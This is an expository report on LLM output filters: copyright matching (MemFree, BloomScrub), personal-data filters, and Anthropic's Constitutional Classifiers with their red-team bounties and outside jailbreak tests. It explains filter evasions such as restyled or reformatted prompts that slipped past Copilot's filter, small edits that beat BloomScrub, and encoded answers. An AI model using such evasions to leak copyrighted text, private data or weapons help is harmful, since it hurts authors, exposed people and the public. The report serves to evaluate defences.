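A filter blocks ordinary phrases if the runs of text it matches are too short, and lets distinctive passages through if they are too long. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens, which they considered cautious, but even that blocks the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and the names of some laws, such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

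To estimate how much legitimate text the filter might block at worst, the researchers checked the reference answers from standard language tests against it. The filter blocked only 3 percent of the ten-token runs in reference summaries of US bills, but 88.6 percent of the summaries contained at least one blocked run. In one Russian test, it blocked 42.9 percent of runs. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. To block less legitimate text, a developer could leave laws and encyclopedias off the filter's list or use longer runs.

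There is still no agreed length for the runs of tokens a filter should match. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses MemFree as a baseline for a newer method and tries runs of three to ten tokens.

### Near-copies that pass

The MemFree filter worked almost exactly as intended. GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter and only four with it. The researchers hadn't put those four on the filter's list because they occurred fewer than ten times in the training data.

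But the model often produced a near-copy instead, without anyone prompting it to evade the filter. When the filter blocked a token, the model might write "&" for "and", misspell a word or change the punctuation, then return to the original text. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass. Exact matching had also understated memorization in models without a filter. When Ippolito and colleagues counted close matches as well, they found up to twice as many memorized passages. They warn that their cutoff for a close match is rough and may count too many passages or too few.

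Copilot's filter had similar gaps. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the filter, introduced that June, as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code. Ippolito and colleagues turned the option on and gave Copilot the start of a famous routine from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped before completing it. But when they put a comment mark before each line of the prompt, Copilot wrote out the whole routine as comments, and when they translated the variable names into French, it completed the routine with French names. Ordinary prompts could also produce near-copies with small errors or different capitalization. Some differed only in spacing, which the filter was supposed to ignore.

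Restyling does reduce how much text an attacker can extract. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences, and it continued 30 of them closely. With doubled spaces it continued 25, and in capitals only 13. For 77 openings of novels, it continued seven in the original style, four with doubled spaces and none in capitals. These results are from 2022, and later models follow instructions about style much better, so restyling may now reduce extraction less. *SCOPE* (2025) still lists paraphrases and minor edits as ways to get past MemFree.

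### Rewriting the matches

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, deal with near-copies by rewriting the whole answer instead of replacing single words. Their system, BloomScrub, works on finished answers and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so a company could add it to a model that it reaches only through another company's interface.

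BloomScrub looks up every run of 25 characters from the model's answer in a Bloom filter, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. It joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a chosen limit, a second language model receives the list of quotations and rewrites the answer to remove them. BloomScrub then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If a long quotation remains after a fixed number of rounds, BloomScrub can decline to answer.

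The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned on news articles to make it memorize them. They gave it the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its output with the entire collection. Without protection, about 20 percent of its answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters.

| | *New York Times* articles | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match with the original, no filter | 542 characters | 314 characters |
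| Longest match, MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters |
| Longest match, BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters |
| BloomScrub answers with a quotation over 100 characters | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BloomScrub answers with a quotation over 50 characters | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| The same, if BloomScrub can decline to answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MemFree's output also stayed much closer to the original articles overall, because it changes only a few tokens. BloomScrub's rewritten answers kept most of the information, and it scored almost the same as the unprotected model on questions about the facts in the articles.

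The guarantee depends on the option to decline, but that option also blocks some harmless answers. The name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long and hard to paraphrase, so a system with a 50-character limit must decline any answer that uses the full name. When Zhang and colleagues allowed BloomScrub to decline, its average relevance score on the *Times* articles fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5.

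The guarantee covers only unbroken quotations from listed text. Doubling spaces or using capital letters no longer helps an attacker, but changing a word every 40 characters would still keep each quotation under the limit. The main experiments used ordinary article openings rather than prompts designed to defeat the filter, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

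### Works missing from the list

A filter that matches text can only catch books on its list. Anchored decoding is designed to work without a list by keeping a powerful model's output statistically close to that of a weaker, "safe" model that was not trained on the protected works. It guarantees a limit on how much more likely the powerful model is than the safe model to produce any given passage.

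The limit can be too loose to rule out copying. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares it with how improbable protected passages are under the safe model, measuring both in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A typical 50-token passage has an improbability of about 160 nats. Anchored decoding, at the setting its designers used, allows 3 nats per token, or 600 for a 200-token answer, which is enough to let the model output the passage with certainty.

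Vijayavallabh proposes generating several drafts from the safe model and choosing the best. With 64 drafts, no passage can become more than 64 times as likely as in a single draft, however long the answer is. But the answer can't be better than the safe model's best draft. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so most companies would probably still prefer a list.

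### Filters in deployed products

GitHub now lets developers choose whether Copilot blocks suggestions that match public code or shows them with a link to the source and any licence it could find. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. The index is refreshed every few months, so very recent code may be missing. Matches occur in less than 1 percent of suggestions. For a programmer who wants to respect a licence, a link to the source may be more useful than a blocked suggestion, but it doesn't stop someone who is trying to copy.

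Google's Gemini models have a recitation filter, which ends an answer early and returns the code RECITATION. Google Cloud's *FinishReason* says only that the system flagged the response for "unauthorized citations". The filter can't distinguish a text's owner from other users. Halas reported in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* that it had interrupted a translation of material from Halas's own website. A forum reply said the filter could not be bypassed, but suggested making the output more random or trying again.

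The fine-tuning experiments in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* give some idea of how well this filter works. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer that named the book it had been about to quote. The table gives the longest word-for-word match in a single output for five of the books that triggered such refusals.

| Book | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Game of Thrones* | 109 words | 444 words | 452 words |
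| *The Da Vinci Code* | 59 words | 201 words | 268 words |
| *Interpreter of Maladies* | 45 words | 96 words | 122 words |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 292 words | 445 words | 45 words |
| *Sapiens* | 445 words | 327 words | 393 words |

The filter probably explains at least part of Gemini's low figures in the first three rows. Low figures can have other causes, since DeepSeek produced only 45 words of *Fifty Shades of Grey* without Google's filter. The filter clearly failed for *Sapiens*, where Gemini had the longest match of the three models. Even for *A Game of Thrones*, Gemini's coverage was 61.2 percent, not far below GPT-4o's 69.2 percent. Coverage pools the matches from 100 outputs per summary, so the outputs that passed the filter largely made up for those it blocked.

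The researchers infer from the refusals that Google keeps copies of these books and compares answers with them. The refusals may not prove this, because a Bloom filter can detect copied text without storing it in readable form. But a plain Bloom filter can't identify which book a passage came from, so Google must have at least an index that links passages to titles.

### Finding personal data by its form

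A provider rarely has a list of the personal details that its model might reveal, so most filters for personal data look for the typical form of such details. Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to find the names of people, places and organizations. Microsoft's Presidio combines the two methods. When Furukawa and Oprea used it to clean training data, it missed nearly half of the locations.

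In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) tested Presidio as an output filter. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two collections of reports about cyberattacks, then prompted it with harmless parts of the reports. The model revealed between 12 and 22 percent of the email addresses, internet addresses and other sensitive details in the reports, depending on the collection and the kind of data.

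Presidio caught standard email and internet addresses reliably but missed many disguised ones, such as email addresses with "(at)" in place of "@". Security reports often disguise addresses this way to prevent accidental clicks. The researchers added patterns for common disguises, but each new disguise needs another pattern. Presidio also had trouble with software versions and port numbers, which identify services on a computer. A port number such as 80 looks like any other number unless the surrounding words explain it.

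CTIGuardian, their alternative, gives a language model a few worked examples and uses it first to reject prompts that seem to be seeking private details, then to rewrite the answers to the remaining prompts without any such details. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, no email or internet addresses leaked from either collection, but up to 1.9 percent of port numbers and 6.7 percent of software versions did. With Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, up to 10.8 percent of software versions leaked.

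CTIGuardian leaked less than Presidio in every category, but the comparison somewhat favours CTIGuardian because it could also reject prompts, while Presidio checked only the answers. The scores also count only exact matches, so a detail the model changed slightly would count as removed even if a reader could still work it out. The prompt check was far from reliable by itself, since GPT-4o mini let through 10.4 percent of the intrusive prompts in one collection and rejected 10 percent of the harmless ones in the other.

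Presidio replaces an email address with a label showing that an email address was there, which gives an attacker a reason to keep trying at that point in the text. CTIGuardian rewrites the sentence so that the gap doesn't show, but it removes every detail of the listed kinds, private or not. A security analyst may need the internet address that an attack came from, just as someone who is ill may need a pharmacy's phone number.

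### Why not list the private facts?

A filter that used a list of the phone numbers to protect would block the private number and let the pharmacy's through. But people would have to give the provider their numbers and report any changes, and the list would be a valuable target for thieves.

Storing the numbers in a Bloom filter hides them only partly. Suppose the filter has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and a stalker who has stolen it knows the first six digits of someone's number. The stalker could look up all 10,000 possible endings and narrow them down to about 100 false matches, the real number and any other listed numbers that begin the same way. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would block fewer numbers that aren't on the list, but would leave the stalker with only about one false match. The provider could build a secret key into the hash functions, which would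 make a stolen filter useless without the key. A stalker might still find the number by asking the chatbot to repeat candidates and noting which ones it refuses to write.

A list of novels carries much less risk, because the books are already on sale. A novel also has thousands of distinctive runs of words, so a filter that misses one has many more chances to catch the text, whereas it has only one chance to catch a phone number.

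### Nothing to match for hazardous knowledge

To filter hazardous knowledge, a developer could list every sentence of the most dangerous papers, but the filter would miss a method that the model explained in different words. A list of technical terms would catch more hazardous text, but it would also catch many lectures and homework questions. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data with only a list of terms, they removed harmless biology text too.

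Rewriting doesn't help with hazardous knowledge either. BloomScrub removes an article's wording and keeps its information, which suits both publishers and readers, but hazardous information is still dangerous in different words. Developers therefore rely on classifiers that assess the meaning of a prompt or an answer.

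## Red-team trials of safety classifiers

Developers test their safety classifiers by hiring people to attack them (red-teaming) or by offering rewards for successful attacks (bounties). Standard test questions can't show how well a classifier will hold up, because attackers will try things that no test contains. Anthropic has published detailed results for Constitutional Classifiers, a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

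Testers in these trials look for a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as more dangerous than an attack that works once. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily check the answers, so they would need reliable, detailed help with many questions.

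### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that describe what the model may and may not help with. It allows high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers turn the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category of the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
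2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rework some of them in the style of known attacks.
3. Another model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers train the classifier on all of this, plus a large set of ordinary harmless questions.

When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because a classifier trained without it blocks too many harmless questions.

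The first version used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After every token of the answer, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read the answer as the model wrote it, but the system couldn't take back text already on the screen.

### The first trials

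Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best reported attack got answers to five.

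One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Protection therefore also depends on the software that blocks flagged text.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use and refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. On a sample of the testers' prompts, an unprotected model gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent, probably because many of the prompts no longer asked exactly the original question. Refusal training reduced this to 14 percent. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 percent.

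A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it lowered the attacks' success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent.

Anthropic opened this system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions. According to Anthropic's account of the demonstration, nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on the challenge, and Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

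The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its own service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But the result is a reason not to read too much into the earlier trial, in which participants spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

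### Reading an answer together with its question

In the first version, one classifier read the prompts and the other read the answers, so neither could assess an answer in the context of its question. For example, "About two hours, on the low setting" is harmless as an answer to a question about soup, but it might not be as an answer to a different question.

In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It processes the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens with the prompt still in context. Because a larger model now had to process every answer, the exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the older pair.

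They reduced the compute needed by adding a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and passes about 10 percent of them to the larger one, which decides whether to block. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal. Together with other improvements, this made the system use 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining compute, since it had to read everything.

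### Probes inside the model

The final version uses a first stage that costs almost nothing. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The model has to compute them anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ denotes the activations at token *t*, and zₜ is a score that rises as the text looks more harmful. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

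A simple probe gives too many false alarms, because one odd token can produce a high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also had to solve a problem with the training examples, which carry one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent throughout the shared paragraph, since half of its examples have the harmful label. To avoid this, the researchers give each position in the text a different weight in training:

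weight of position t = exp(z̄ₜ) / sum of exp(z̄) over all positions

The averaged score, z̄, is negative where the probe classifies the text as harmless. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the harmless opening has almost no influence. But a confident false alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily against the probe, which suits a system that ends the answer after a single alarm.

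Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so a combination of the two caught more attacks than either one alone. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the comparisons between probes and classifiers used about 7,000 recorded attacks, none of them designed to fool a probe. The bounty on the finished system is better evidence because the testers were attacking the probe too.

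### How often the testers succeeded

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each design and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that succeed on more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
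| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs much less compute. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker, because testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. If it were no better than the older pair, testers would be expected to find about four in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. On the same assumption, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed is about 20 percent for the exchange classifier and about 5 percent for the two-stage version. These figures treat queries as independent attempts, but one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between trials.

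The two-stage version has the strongest statistical case for an improvement over the older pair, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. No bounty participant had found an attack that answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Attackers had an easier standard to meet with the final system, but no attack answered all eight in even half the detail.

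Testing the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the first version's 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent, which would make the drop about a third. The new system also refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

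A false-alarm rate averaged over all users does not show which users are affected most. The first version's extra refusals were more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A chemist may trigger the filter often, even if someone who uses a chatbot to write emails never does.

### What a bounty can prove

A bounty measures how much effort it took particular people to break a particular system. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final version took its discoverer 30 hours to find. But the other testers' time also counts, because an attacker can't know in advance who will succeed. With their time included, finding one high-risk vulnerability took about 1,700 hours of skilled work.

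A bounty cannot show that no universal jailbreak exists. If each query had the same small chance *p* of revealing one, the chance of finding none in 198,000 queries would be (1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent only if *p* is greater than about one in 66,000. A lower rate could easily go undetected in the trial and still matter for a chatbot with millions of users. Attackers also learn from their failures and share what they find, so the real odds may be worse than a constant *p* suggests.

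Bounty participants also differ from real attackers. Testers in the later trials received sample questions with the grading criteria, which made their work easier. But they could earn at most $35,000, and a well-funded group might invest far more. The hours are partly the testers' own estimates. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, anyone can copy it without repeating the work until the developer blocks it.

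Partial success is less useful to attackers who need a detailed answer at every step of a long process, a scenario that Sharma and colleagues describe. Their most successful tester got such answers to six of the ten questions. If partial answers were useless, an attacker with a 60 percent chance of success at each step would have a 0.6 percent chance of completing ten steps. This is only an illustration, since the steps in a real process vary in difficulty and a partial answer may be enough for an expert. Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate.

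### Can any filter decide what a text means?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no classifier can filter meaning perfectly. The first of their two main arguments concerns computer programs. Language models can write programs, and a provider may want to block any that behave harmfully. According to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A perfect filter for malicious programs therefore can't exist.

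The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly cover real ones. It also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify. Such a filter would block every malicious program, but also many useful ones.

Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose that a model can put its answers into any code a user describes, and that the user can decode them. For any text the filter permits, there is a code in which that text stands for a forbidden one, so a filter that had to stop every forbidden meaning would have to block the permitted text too. Such a filter must therefore block either every text or none.

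The proof is sound, but it assumes the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a filter that reads prompts and answers together, and that they didn't consider filters that use a model's internal activations. The 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers reads both together and uses these activations. The problem with programs remains, though, and an attacker may still combine several answers that are each permissible.

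The usual reply is that a filter doesn't need to be perfect. Antivirus programs can't recognize every possible virus, but people use them because they stop many of those in circulation. Anthropic argued similarly in 2025 that the few jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to discover. Glukhov and colleagues agree that classifiers can make attacks harder, but object to treating them as a guarantee. They recommend controlling access as well, so that trusted users can do more than unknown ones.

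The proof and the reply can both be right, because the proof is about whether attacks can be ruled out with certainty, while the reply is about how difficult they are. That difficulty is enough protection if attacks take more resources than most attackers have and the developer can find and block new ones quickly. It is much less reassuring if a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe.

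### Tests by outsiders in 2026

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest field cost only $24. A teenager could afford these lower amounts, while a cost of $14,000 would stop casual attackers but not an organized group.

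OpenAI's defences for GPT-5.6 resemble Anthropic's. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, a fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block the answer. The larger versions of GPT-5.6 also have classifiers that read activations and can pause an answer while another check runs. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks.

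Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, report that the UK AI Security Institute found several universal jailbreaks before GPT-5.6's release, often within hours. The institute had access that ordinary users lack, which probably explains much of the difference from FAR.AI's result. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the attacks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

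A month earlier, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic disabled the model for all users because it couldn't verify their nationality. Both cases concern cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence about classifiers for biological or chemical weapons. But they show that skilled people can quickly get past new safeguards in a field where harmless and harmful work look similar.

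*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) describes tests in which Cisco's researchers got past the biology safeguards of major chatbots within five messages. Success rates reached 88 percent, and no model resisted every attempt. These figures don't contradict FAR.AI's, because an attack can succeed on one question without being a universal jailbreak.

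A model may also answer hazardous questions without any attack. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. It answered 99 percent of safe prompts. Even a filter that is hard to trick can miss too many hazardous questions, and a bounty that measures only resistance to attack would not detect this.

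Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success against Gemini, and about 210 against GPT-6.2 Astra. A provider that watches for repeated attempts has more time to act in the second case.

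### Would this work for books or phone numbers?

A developer could in principle write a constitution for copyright or privacy and train a classifier on it. The classifier might catch some things that text matching misses, such as a close paraphrase of a novel or a series of questions about where a private person lives. But Anthropic's published trials cover only weapons. Copyrighted text and personal data also raise a problem that checking the prompt and answer together doesn't solve.

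The rules for weapons cover content that almost nobody needs from a public chatbot. A provider can refuse it to everyone except researchers it has checked, much as OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive abilities in biology and cybersecurity for trusted users. But whether a chatbot may reproduce a page of a novel can depend on who asks and why. The author may want to revise it, a critic may want to quote it, and someone else may want to avoid paying for the book. The text is the same in each case, and the classifier can't verify any purpose stated in the prompt.

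A phone number is harder still, because the same sentence could give a woman's number to her doctor's office or to a stalker, and the stalker can claim to be calling from that office. To tell them apart, a provider would have to verify who is asking and whether the woman has agreed, and would then hold even more personal data. It could instead refuse to give out any private person's number. That would protect her but would also turn away people with good reasons to ask, and the classifier would still have to identify which numbers are private.

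Constitutional Classifiers can also be effective even if they let a few answers through, because building a weapon requires many correct steps. A filter for personal data has less room for error, since a single leaked phone number is enough for a stalker.

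## What usage records show

Few chatbot users try to extract protected content, so experimental attacks don't show how often it appears in ordinary use. Some of the best evidence on that comes from the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. On October 23, 2026, the company told a federal court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 conversations.

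### Counting copies in real conversations

The same count appears in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, next to rates from the publishers' experts. The expert for the *New York Times* and the Daily News group found almost the same rate, 0.00011 percent. The rates for three other publishers ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00002 percent. The lowest rate would mean less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have searched a larger collection. In March, a judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million older conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

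In a companion brief, OpenAI (2026) describes similar searches for 212 books by writers such as John Grisham and George R. R. Martin. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* gives a combined count for the news articles.

| Search | Conversations | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 1 in 830,000 |
| News articles, opening expert reports | 108 million | 68 | 1 in 1.6 million |
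| Books, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Books, the authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The two sides' counts are similar, so there is no serious doubt that long copied passages are rare in these logs. The plaintiffs maintain that the models reproduce their work for users, but the public version of the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) blacks out nearly all the evidence on this point.

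### What the rate depends on

These rates cover only the works in the lawsuits, so a search for every copyrighted text would find more matches. The publishers are suing over about 10.8 million articles, many of them decades old. The choice of works greatly affects the number of matches. Just 212 books produced more than half as many matches as the millions of articles, although the book count also includes near-verbatim copies. This fits the experiments in which models memorized far more of famous books than of obscure ones.

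The rate also depends on how long a match has to be. OpenAI gives the longest verbatim news matches as 29 and 43 words, so at least one expert must have counted passages shorter than the 37 or so words that researchers usually require. Of the 14 book matches, 12 were no longer than 32 words, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. A looser definition would give a much higher figure. In 2025 the publishers' expert expected 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant material, according to OpenAI (2025), but "relevant" covers more than word-for-word copying.

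Michael Aerni and colleagues used a much looser definition in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or tutorial, and looked for runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. These runs made up to 15 percent of the chatbots' text, a larger share than in text people wrote for the same tasks. Fifty characters is only eight to ten words, so many of the runs may be stock phrases. This result and OpenAI's can both be right, because Aerni and colleagues counted short overlaps with anything on the web, while OpenAI counted longer passages from listed works. The models Aerni and colleagues tested are also at least two years old.

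Finally, the logs show only how often text got past OpenAI's safeguards, so they don't measure how much the models had memorized. OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and runs a Bloom filter on their output. It fills the filter with passages that the models were especially likely to reproduce, according to its own tests.

The 88 million older conversations predate OpenAI's filter, so they could help show how much difference it made. The rates for all 108 million conversations are lower than those for the newer 20 million alone, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the filter had prevented most copying. But different experts did the counting, perhaps by different rules, and the older logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. Some of the matches in the newer sample may therefore come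 from web search rather than memorization.

### Disputes about the sample

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10 percent of the conversations chosen for the sample, leaving too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web. It also alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations and compressed tens of billions more, making them unsearchable. The motion was still pending in September, according to PPC Land.

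Replacing a tenth of the sample could not by itself hide widespread copying. Even if the 2 million missing conversations contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be only about one in 440,000, roughly double the reported rate.

Redactions could also cause errors, because a redaction in the middle of a copied paragraph could split one long match into two short ones that a search would miss. OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, which it says were meant to protect users' privacy, and the judge called the result unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses.

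The conversations that were never eligible for the sample may matter more. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and the accounts of large organizations. Someone who uses a chatbot to get around a paywall might well choose a temporary chat or delete the conversation. The sample also covers only the consumer chatbot, while most of the extraction experiments on commercial models used programming interfaces. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from those interfaces.

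### Why a low average doesn't rule out a successful attack

Both sides in the news case also ran experiments. OpenAI's expert sent the models prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This agrees with the logs but adds little to them, because if the outputs were independent, it would rule out only copying rates above about one in 23,000.

Deliberate attempts recovered more text. The same expert used adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their text. Experts for three of the publisher groups sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that the public can't use. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each of these. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, so even 1 percent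 would be 60,000. In the books case, the authors' expert sent 5.3 million prompts, most of which contained passages from the books. The longest unbroken passage returned was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, more than 15 times as long as the longest match that OpenAI's expert found in the users' conversations.

A simple formula shows how such results can coexist with a tiny average. Let *a* be the share of conversations that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks that succeed and *r* the rate of copying in all other conversations:

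average rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

A low average rate of copying may mean that the safeguards work, or only that hardly anyone is trying to defeat them. Suppose one conversation in ten million is an attack and every attack succeeds. A sample of 20 million conversations would contain about two successful attacks. If the sample would otherwise contain 22 copied passages, an expert would find about 24 and have no reason to suspect that the safeguards had failed against every attack.

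Users could probably tell where most of the copied text in the logs came from. OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 news cases. If that judgement is right, only the other five could include someone who received copied text unknowingly, such as a novelist given another writer's sentences.

### Developers' records of biological misuse

For hazardous knowledge, the public evidence comes mainly from developers' own accounts of misuse. Anthropic published its third such report on September 10, 2026, covering December 2025 to August 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), in one case someone asked for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such research could also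 lead to better vaccines, so the block does not show whether the person meant harm.

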